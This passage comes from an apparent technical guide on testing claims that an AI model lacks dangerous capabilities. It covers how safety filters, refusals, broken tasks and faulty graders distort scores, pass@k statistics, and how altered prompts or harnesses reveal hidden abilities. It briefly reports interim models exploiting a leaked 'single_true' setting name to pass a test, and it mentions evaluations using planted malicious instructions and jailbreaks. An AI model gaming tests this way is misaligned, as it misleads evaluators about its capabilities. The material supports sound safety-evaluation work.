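SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra before its release but used a different correction. According to OpenAI, SecureBio tested the model with the production filters off, excluded every question it refused and reported accuracy on the rest. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. This figure estimates Astra's accuracy when it answers. It isn't an upper bound, because it would be too low if Astra had refused mainly the questions it was most likely to get right.

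OpenAI's correction has the opposite problem. The adjusted score can rise when the model has gained no ability. Suppose more safety training makes the model in the 100-task example refuse 15 more tasks, 8 of which it used to solve and 7 of which it used to get wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved / refused / broken / wrong | 40 / 20 / 5 / 35 | 32 / 35 / 5 / 28 |
| Raw score | 40% | 32% |
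| Refused and broken tasks dropped | 53% | 53% |
| Refusals counted as successes | 60% | 67% |

The adjusted score counts refusals as correct answers, so more refusals can raise the score but never lower it, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes very large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

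SecureBio's method is therefore better for comparing one model with the next, and OpenAI's is better for supporting a claim that a model can't do something. Testing a helpful-only model can largely remove the need for either method. OpenAI used one in its tests for the more severe "Critical" level of biological risk, where it expected many refusals.

### Safeguards in outside tests of Claude Fable 5

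Outside evaluators often can't get a helpful-only model, and they may not know which model answered. They faced both problems in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. On some topics, Fable's safeguards passed requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

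Anthropic's launch chart, as VibeCodeHQ (2026) describes it, shows how misleading a blocked test can be. Mythos 5 scored 88.4, 24.0, 83.8 and 38.7 on four tests of offensive cyber skills. Fable 5 scored 0.0 on all four because its safeguards blocked the tasks. An evaluator who had access only to Fable and ignored why it failed would have concluded that it lacked these skills, even though its hacking skills are among the strongest available.

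*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers dealt with requests that the filters flagged. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered these requests. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Developers who connected their own software to the model got no answer to flagged requests unless they turned on the fallback to Opus.

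That software could easily mislabel the missing answers. According to ClaudeKit's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a blocked request returned the usual HTTP success code, with "refusal" given as the reason for stopping in a separate field. A harness that checked only for error codes could have graded the empty answer and recorded it as wrong. The word "refusal" is also confusing, because a filter declined the request rather than the model, which makes this a safeguard block under the labels above.

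The testers scored these cases in different ways:

- Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, included the answers from Opus 4.8 in a blended score. The fallback was active on about 8% of tasks in its main index and 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge.
- Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the fallback and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the choice moved Fable 5 from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place.
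- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the work that Fable 5 did alone from the work that Opus 4.8 took over. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%.
- The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to keep its questions private.

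Only blocked questions can account for the 37.6-point gap between the two Vals AI scores, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions and got at least 89% of those right. A reviewer can't work this out from a blended score. The average rate of intervention doesn't help much either. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Vals AI found that they blocked almost every question about biology and cybersecurity, the subjects that matter most in a safety case.

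Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times. It suspended both models on June 12 because of US export controls. When they returned on July 1, Fable had a stricter cybersecurity filter, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flagged more harmless coding requests than before. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new filter had cut fallbacks in biology by about 85%, though Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model.

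In September, Anthropic published scores for both versions of the next release, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filters, although the tasks were in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of the gap could be noise. On two other tests, Anthropic gave Fable zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. In one test of resistance to attacks, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable, so the overall result is weak evidence about Fable's own model.

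Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes a single model, with strong safeguards on the public version, Fable. Organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. An evaluator without that access can measure what Fable gives its users, but can't show that the underlying model is unable to do what the safeguards block.

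### Cut-off outputs and disputed grades

An output limit can be just as misleading, even when every model gets the same one. Yang and Hou collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on competition mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen outputs on the mathematics problems ended before the model gave an answer, compared with 5 of the 300 DeepSeek outputs. None of the 750 outputs on the science questions ended before an answer.

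An automatic grader gave the Qwen models no credit for 77 of their 450 mathematics outputs. Of these, 49 were cut off at the token limit, and only 24 were complete answers that the grader judged wrong. Yang and Hou retested the DeepSeek models with a higher limit of 8,192 tokens, and no outputs were cut off. Of the five that had been cut off before, the grader now marked three correct and two wrong. Five outputs are too few to predict how the 49 Qwen outputs would have turned out, but they show that a model whose answer is cut off may or may not be able to solve the problem.

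The grader was also unreliable. Yang and Hou asked three language models from different developers to review 164 mathematics answers that the grader had not accepted. As a check, they mixed in 100 answers whose status they knew, and the judges got all of them right. The judges unanimously accepted 118 of the disputed answers and unanimously rejected 21, leaving 25 ambiguous. Agreement was high, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.851, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the judges were right.

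At the lower limit, the DeepSeek models were 7.89 percentage points behind the Qwen models before the review and 6.89 points ahead after it. DeepSeek gained more partly because the judges reviewed 70 of its 75 unsuccessful outputs but only 24 of Qwen's 77. An evaluator who compares a model with a baseline should therefore recheck both equally. Yang and Hou counted the ambiguous answers as wrong, but for an inability claim, the cautious choice is to count them as correct.

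### Broken tasks and faulty graders

A model may fail a task repeatedly because it lacks the capability or because the task is unsolvable. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed and found flaws in 59.4% of them, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). Many of the tests required a specific function name that the prompt never mentioned.

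This problem gets worse as models improve. If 5 tasks in a set of 100 are unsolvable, they account for 8% of the failures of a model that solves 40 tasks and 50% of the failures of a model that solves 90. The strongest models' failures therefore need the most careful checking.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and the researcher supervising them judged 200 tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 249 to be broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details the prompt didn't specify, and some prompts left out requirements or misled the model. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

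The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% were broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks were both broken and passed. An evaluator who inspects only the failures will miss these broken tasks, and dropping only the broken tasks that a model failed would inflate its score. It is better to decide which tasks are broken without looking at which systems passed them, then repair or remove those tasks for every system.

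OpenAI found similar faults while testing Astra. SEC-bench Pro tests how well models find security flaws in software. Its public grader didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added an AI agent that read each attempt and checked whether repairing the relevant files would stop the attack. OpenAI also found that some problems in OPQA, a test it had used to track whether AI could help improve AI, were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

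One fault made a test easier. Models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment included the phrase "single_true". A leak like this can make a model look more capable than it is, which is at least an error on the side of caution when a developer is arguing that the model lacks a capability. An unsolvable task makes a model look less capable, and a developer who wants to show inability has little incentive to look for such tasks.

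## Repeat the attempts and work out what zero successes shows

After an evaluator has repaired the broken tasks and dealt with the refusals, blocks and cut-off runs, the remaining failures are wrong answers. Some come from missing ability and some are slips. The evaluator often can't tell which from a transcript, but another attempt might help, because a model that has the ability will usually succeed eventually. The evaluator has to decide how many attempts to run, how to score a mixture of successes and failures, and what to conclude if every attempt fails.

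### Two scores from the same ten runs

Suppose the security agent attacks a server ten times and breaks in twice. An attacker who can try five times cares about the chance of at least one success, which is pass@5. To estimate it, the evaluator can imagine picking five of the ten runs at random. There are 252 possible picks, and 56 of them come entirely from the eight failures. The chance of five failures is therefore 56/252, or 22%, and pass@5 is 78%.

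For n attempts with c successes, the general formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If fewer than k attempts failed, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 100%. The formula can't be used for k above n, because nobody can pick twenty runs from ten.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many evaluations. If the true success rate is p, the probability that all the attempts in any given set of k fail is (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all the possible sets doesn't change that. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 67%, but this method gives too low an estimate on average, which makes an inability argument look stronger than it is.

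The companion score, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give its unbiased estimate as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With two successes in ten attempts, pass^5 is zero. If the agent had broken in eight times, pass^5 would be 22% and pass@5 would be 100%. On a single task, the two scores are equal when the model always succeeds or always fails, so a gap between them is a sign of unreliability. For example, a model that succeeds half the time has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

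An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so pass@k is the right score for most inability claims. A defense, however, has to hold every time. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it counted the model as successful only if it withstood all n attacks in the budget. This score is the defender's pass^n, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n.

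The choice of score can change which model looks stronger. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks, mostly office work done through one or more software services. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82.4%, but Gemini solved only 57.8% every time (pass^3), compared with 70.4% for Claude. When the researchers made some of the services' replies fail or stall, raising the fault rate from zero to 60%, pass@3 barely changed for the three models they tested, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. An evaluator who suspects that an unreliable test environment caused some of the failures should therefore look first at pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.

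### What an average hides

An average success rate doesn't reveal either score. Two agents could each succeed on 10% of attempts over 100 tasks, even if one solves every task one time in ten and the other always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Solves every task one time in ten | Always solves a tenth of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 10% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 65% | 10% |
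| pass^10 | Almost 0% | 10% |

Retrying makes the first agent far more dangerous but has no effect on the second. The evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Putting the overall average success rate into the formula would give 65% for both agents.

Repeating attempts also can't replace testing more tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average, but the correct figure was 7.3 points. The extra attempts gave a precise estimate of the agent's success rate on those 20 tasks but didn't show how it would do on others. The same problem arises whenever a developer tests a few attacks and makes a claim about attacks in general.

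### How often models fail tasks they can do

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses data from a public benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with everyday software, such as calendars and spreadsheets. Lee looked at the 2,286 model-task pairs that had exactly three runs. The model failed all three runs in 65.0% of pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%.

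About 15% of all failed runs belong to the mixed pairs, where a test using only that run would have missed an ability the model showed on another. The true share of slips is probably higher, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail three times in a row 73% of the time, and would then appear in Lee's count as part of a pair that always fails.

Lee also found that, in the mixed pairs, successful runs kept slightly closer to the set of tools that other models used when they succeeded. The difference wasn't detectable in the first half of a run, and one unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that drifting off the usual path causes these failures. It is also possible that agents start using unusual tools because they are already in trouble. Under either explanation, the failures look like errors that build up during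 a run rather than gaps in what the model knows.

A capable model can still fail a task after repeated attempts. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave agents tasks such as changing a user's password, first in a clean environment and then with hazards added. The hazards included an email from one of the user's contacts asking for a different password, malicious instructions planted in a record, and an error message that didn't say whether an action had gone through. For the 13 models that ran four times, Lia and Dipta measured the gap between the share of tasks the model solved every time and the share it solved at least once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this gap widened from 9 to 27 percentage points when all the hazards were present.

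GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the tasks on a single attempt without the hazards, but with them it solved only 44% at least once in four attempts. Lia and Dipta call it a loss of capability when the model no longer solves a task on any attempt. That label seems too strong for many of these failures. If an agent sets the wrong password on every attempt because it tends to obey the wrong person, it still has the ability to set the right one.

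The security company Irregular reports both a model's average success rate and the number of scenarios it solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that the model succeeded on 59% of its attempts at a set of long, multi-stage cyberattacks and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If the average weights each scenario equally, Astra succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the nine it solved. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 27%, yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that it solved seven of the eleven scenarios in an earlier version of the test. A reviewer who saw only the 27% might have thought that Sol was incapable of most of these attacks.

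On another of Irregular's tests, which uses real software and devices, neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group. How much a result like that shows depends on how many attempts the models made.

### What zero successes rules out

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A long run of failures therefore rules out high values of p. By convention, the evaluator rules out any value that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

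upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer once there are thirty or more. The evaluator needs 299 straight failures to exclude a success rate of 1%.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.99% |
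| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

The last column shows why a low bound may not be low enough. An attacker with 1,000 independent tries at a success rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who ran the same agent 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

There is a simple rule for an attacker with k tries. After n failures, the highest chance of a successful campaign that the evaluator can't exclude is

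1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If the evaluator makes as many attempts as the attacker can, k equals n and this chance is 95%, so matching the attacker's number of attempts shows very little. To bring the chance below 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker.

This makes a great difference for the two servers described earlier, where the developer claimed that an attacker had less than a 10% chance of success. On the custom server, which allows one attempt, 29 straight failures would support the claim. On the commercial server, where the attacker can afford 500 attempts on a private copy, the claim would need 14,217 straight failures. At $2 per attempt, testing a claim about an attacker with $1,000 would cost about $28,000. Time is also an obstacle, since a long attack may take hours to run.

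Ten straight failures are too few to exclude a success rate of one in four, but that upper bound isn't an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. The opposite mistake, being too sure that the rate is zero, is easier to make because standard software produces that result automatically. With no successes, the estimated pass@k is zero for every k, and, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, the usual estimate of its standard error is also zero. A result reported as "0% ± 0%" looks certain, even though the evaluator may have run the task only three times.

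An evaluator who can't run thousands of attempts can sometimes measure a small probability by splitting the task into steps. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests this for tasks that are too hard for current models. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the agent completes the first on 20% of attempts, the second on 10% of the attempts that reach it, and the third on 5% of the attempts that reach it. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. A hundred attempts at the whole attack would probably produce no successes, but the evaluator would probably see some at every step by running a hundred attempts at each.

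The evaluator has to start the agent's second step from the kind of position the agent's own first step would produce, because a tidier one would make the attack look too easy. There may also be a route that skips a step, which would make the product of the steps' success rates too low.

### Set the threshold and the sample size together

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator picks a threshold, p₀, for the success rate that would be dangerous, and starts by assuming that the system is at or above it. The developer may claim that the capability is absent only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. An ordinary significance test would instead start by assuming that there is no effect, so a small, inconclusive study would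 let the developer keep saying that the model is safe.

The test is one-sided because only a rate above the threshold would refute the claim. It can allow for some successes. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, the developer can pass with no successes in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. The developer must choose one of these in advance. Starting with 299 attempts and moving to 473 after a success would give a dangerous system a second chance to pass.

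Power is the probability that a test will support a claim when the claim is true. Suppose the developer claims that the agent's success rate is below 1%, and the real rate is 0.1%. The agent has a 74% chance of failing all 299 attempts, so the test would fail to support this true claim about one time in four. With 473 attempts and one permitted success, the power rises to 92%. A test with ten attempts has no power against a 1% threshold, because a system exactly at the threshold would fail all ten about 90% of the time, so even ten failures can't support the claim.

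Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. The models may have lacked the capabilities, but the tests had too little chance of showing it.

They also describe a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as there is enough. They report that it can cut the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability really is absent. To see how it works, take a threshold of 1% and suppose the developer expects the true rate to be 0.1%. The evaluator keeps a running score that compares how well the two rates explain the results:

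1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
4. If the score reaches 20, stop and conclude that the rate is below 1%.
5. If it falls to 0.2, stop and give up the claim.

The upper limit of 20 keeps the risk of wrongly clearing a system at the threshold to 5%. The lower limit keeps the risk of wrongly rejecting a system with a 0.1% success rate to 20%. If the agent never succeeds, the test ends after 332 attempts, whereas a test of fixed length needs 473 to keep both risks this low. A success in the first 77 attempts ends the test immediately, and a later one adds about 254 to the number of failures needed to clear the system. Unlike in the fixed test, the evaluator can check the results at any time without raising the risk of error.

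A safety case may cover many capabilities, and each extra test adds another chance of a mistake. If a developer tested ten capabilities that were all exactly at the threshold, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for this. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the tests. With ten capabilities, each test gets 0.5%, and the number of failures needed to exclude a success rate of 1% rises from 299 to 528. The Simes correction ranks the results and sets a less strict limit for each one down the list.

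A developer who publishes a list of whichever capabilities the tests found absent needs to correct for running ten tests. The correction is unnecessary if the developer will claim only that all ten are absent, and only if all ten tests pass. If any capability is present, its own test has at most a 5% chance of missing it, so the chance of wrongly making the claim is also at most 5%.

### What more attempts can't fix

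All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the prompt leaves out a tool that the agent needs, the 299th attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, and the whole run provides little more evidence than one attempt. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a one-in-two chance that the agent has the ability, and a one-in-five chance that a fault in the setup would make even an able agent fail every time. However many times the agent fails, the reviewer should still give it at least a one-in-six chance of having the ability, and would need to test it in a different setup to justify a lower figure.

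Attackers' attempts don't have to be independent either. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the standard formula excludes methods that learn from earlier failures. An evaluator who expects attackers to use such methods has to count a whole adaptive campaign as one attempt and repeat the whole campaign.

Pooling failures from different tasks can hide an agent's ability to do a dangerous one. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks three times each and fails all 300 attempts. Its average success rate is probably below 1%, but each task has only three failures, so the upper bound on the success rate for any single task is 63%. The agent could succeed half the time on one of the tasks and still have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three attempts at it. If success on that task would take down a power grid, the low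 average doesn't show that the agent is safe. The evaluator should identify which tasks would be enough to cause serious harm and repeat each one as many times as its own threshold requires.

Luck causes the opposite problem by making a model look more capable than it is. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options will answer 94% of them correctly at least once in ten attempts. Grading errors have a similar effect. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100 failed attempts. Before treating a high pass@k as a sign of ability, the evaluator should compare it with the score that guessing would earn at the same k, and read the transcripts of the successes. Random guessing inflates pass^k much less, although a model that always answers "B" would be right on every attempt for about a quarter of the questions.

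An inflated pass@k at least makes an inability argument more cautious, though it may count successes an attacker couldn't recognize.

### From sixteen attempts to a thousand

An evaluator with 16 attempts per task may need to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues examine the methods researchers use to extrapolate the pass@k curve. The most common one fits a power law, in which pass@k is proportional to a fixed power of k, to the measured part of the curve. They object that the measured points aren't independent because they come from the same attempts, that some points are much more precise than others, and that some sets of tasks don't follow a power law at all. Even when a set does, the power law may appear only at values of k far beyond the data.

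Their own method assumes that success rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The evaluator fits a and b to the counts of successes, then calculates pass@k as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the curve. The spread of success rates greatly affects the result. With a = 1 and b = 9, the average success rate is 10% and pass@1000 is 99%. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the average is still 10%, but pass@1000 is only 53% because far more tasks have success rates close to zero.

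Kazdan and colleagues also give the hardest tasks more of the attempts, because those tasks determine the result at large k. They checked the method's predictions against data with 10,000 attempts per problem and found the predictions at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every comparison.

That accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which a few attempts can't confirm. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that if every task gets n attempts, the counts of successes generally don't determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. With one attempt per task, the two agents with a 10% average both solve about a tenth of the tasks, so no number of extra tasks could distinguish them, although their pass@10 scores are 65% and 10%. A second attempt per task would distinguish them, because the first agent solves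 1% of tasks twice and the other solves 10% twice.

More generally, we can estimate the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ from n attempts per problem, but pass@k depends on powers up to p^k. Singh and Singh calculated how much uncertainty this leaves about pass@k when k is larger than n. They used public data in which Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, and worked out what an evaluation with fewer attempts could have established about the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

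| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts | Range consistent with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition mathematics, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Competition programming, 70B model | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

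For the larger model on competition mathematics, the top of the range with 16 attempts is more than 2,600 times the bottom. Increasing to 64 attempts removes almost all of the uncertainty. However, these ranges assume a perfect count from an unlimited number of tasks, and real evaluations have far fewer tasks.

Singh and Singh give a cruder formula that allows for this. If an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, drawn at random from a larger set, and leaves 95 unsolved, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the larger set that ten attempts would leave unsolved runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. Raising 88.7% to the power of 100/10 gives a lower limit of 30% for 100 attempts. The upper limit stays at 98.4%, because extra attempts can't make a solved task unsolved. An attacker with 100 attempts per task could therefore solve between about 2% and 70% of the tasks, and a developer claiming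 inability has to plan for the 70%.

Singh and Singh also tested the beta method on these data, using 64 attempts per task. On three of the four sets, it predicted that more problems would stay unsolved than the full data suggested. For example, it predicted that the larger model would leave 4.3% of competition mathematics problems unsolved, when the best estimate was 3.0%. An error in this direction makes an attacker with many tries look weaker than they are. On school mathematics, the error was much larger and went the other way. Singh and Singh recommend reporting such forecasts separately from direct measurements, along with the range of results consistent with the data if no curve is assumed.

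Even 10,000 failed attempts can leave doubt about whether a model can solve a problem. The larger model never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems. For any one of these, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 0.03%, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have a 26% chance of at least one success.

### Rare successes can disappear in training

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes similar ones more likely. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after this training on about 500 business tasks. Average success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five groups of tasks. With five attempts per task, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it almost vanished. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks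 it could already solve.

Training can also lower pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) studies models that become better on a single attempt but solve fewer distinct problems when given 256 attempts. The losses fall mainly on problems that the original model rarely solves. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and training reinforces any that succeed. If the model's success rate is 1%, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time, so the problem gives it almost nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied, and it may stop producing the rare correct solution before training rewards it.

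Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and 2% of the time on the other half. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time on the easier half and never on the harder half. Its average success rate rises from 21% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would find strong evidence that it can't do the harder tasks, even though an earlier version could.

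Zhou builds on work by Yue and colleagues, who found this pattern across several training methods and kinds of task. Some researchers take such results to mean that pass@k at a large k marks the boundary of a model's capability, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable inside it. There are good reasons not to treat this boundary as fixed. It moves with k. Zhou's cutoffs would put a problem with a 0.1% success rate "out of reach", although an attacker with 1,000 tries would probably solve it. Lucky guesses can also count as solved problems, especially when the answer is a short number. And a model can gain abilities that its earlier samples never showed. Zhou accepts that this can happen through learning from a stronger model or searching for new solutions, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model could do after more training.

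A pass@k result describes one version of a model with a stated number of attempts, so the evaluator of a safety case should test each version that an attacker could obtain. That includes earlier versions if attackers might steal the developer's files or if the developer has also published the original model. The trained model is probably more dangerous in the hands of an attacker with a single attempt, but the original may be more dangerous for someone with thousands. Testing the original fairly takes extra work, because a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may fail simply by not treating the prompt as a request.

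## Change the prompt, the tools and the budget

Only random variation differs between one retry and the next, so retrying can't reveal a fault that affects every attempt. An evaluator has to change the set-up to find such a fault.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a fault of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI's researchers read some of the attempts, they found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again on every turn, and more runs in the same harness would have had the same two faults. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages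 instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

Attempts can also be very similar when the harness works properly. In one puzzle from *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026), a model has to make 24 from 2, 2, 4 and 6. The puzzle has five kinds of solution, but one sampling method gave 6 × 4 + 2 − 2 all 16 times. An evaluator looking for any of the other four kinds would learn little more from those 16 attempts than from one.

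The reviewer in the last section still had to give the agent a one-in-six chance of having the ability, even after endless failures in one set-up. If the agent also fails every time in a second set-up, which has its own, independent one-in-five chance of a hidden fault, that chance falls to one in 26. If the two set-ups share the fault, the chance stays at one in six, so the second set-up should differ from the first as much as possible.

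### Compare each change with a plain retry

If an agent solves 25 of 100 previously failed tasks when an evaluator reruns them with a new prompt, it might have solved as many on a rerun with the old one. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) measures this effect in text-to-video models. On failed prompts that contained a negation, trying again with a new random seed repaired 25.0% of the failures. Two correction methods that had no real effect repaired 24.0% and 25.3%, so without the comparison each would have appeared to fix about a quarter of the failures. The evaluator should therefore rerun the failures as many times in the old set-up as in the new one, and attribute only the difference in repairs to the change.

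With that control in place, the evaluator can work through the possible changes, starting with the cheapest.

| Change | What a gain implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and format | The model had the ability, but the original text got in the way. | Did the new wording also add a missing requirement? |
| Worked examples | The model can do the task after seeing a format or a method. | Which of the two did it need? |
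| Hints and subtasks | The model can do the remaining steps. | Could it have found the missing step itself? |
| Harness and tools | The model can do the task as part of a better system. | Could the attacker get that system? |
| Reasoning effort and token budget | The model can do the task at a higher price. | Did it need longer attempts or just more chances? |

These changes interact, so a prompt that made no difference in a poor harness deserves another try in a better one.

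### Wording, format and examples

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on customer-service tasks and on general tasks such as finding information on the web. They had a language model rewrite each task five times in the style of a real user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their measure of prompt robustness is

min(accuracy with rewritten prompts / accuracy with original prompts, 1)

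A separate test made 20% of the agents' tool calls fail. Most models coped well with these failures, but many remained sensitive to the rewording. The latest models were generally somewhat better.

For an inability argument, the evaluator should use the same runs to count the tasks the agent solved with any wording, then compare that count with the number it solved in the same total number of attempts with the original wording alone. Capping the ratio at 1 hides any improvement, and an average can stay the same even if the agent solves some tasks only with the new wording.

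An evaluator can also split the same text into tokens differently. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that normally receives 1000000 as "100", "000" and "0". Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting computer code into single characters raised its accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. The questions were the same, so the model must already have had much of the ability. But random splits usually lowered its scores, so a failure with unusual input is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

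Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that a small model solved some programming problems only when they split its prompt into tokens in an unusual way. For each of five problems they studied more closely, between 1 and 13 of 256 splits led to a correct program. By modifying the successful splits, they found 459 more that worked on three of those problems, so at least these successes weren't isolated flukes. On average, though, ordinary retries solved more problems than either unusual splits or typos. Evaluators should probably supplement retries with altered input, mainly on tasks the model has never solved.

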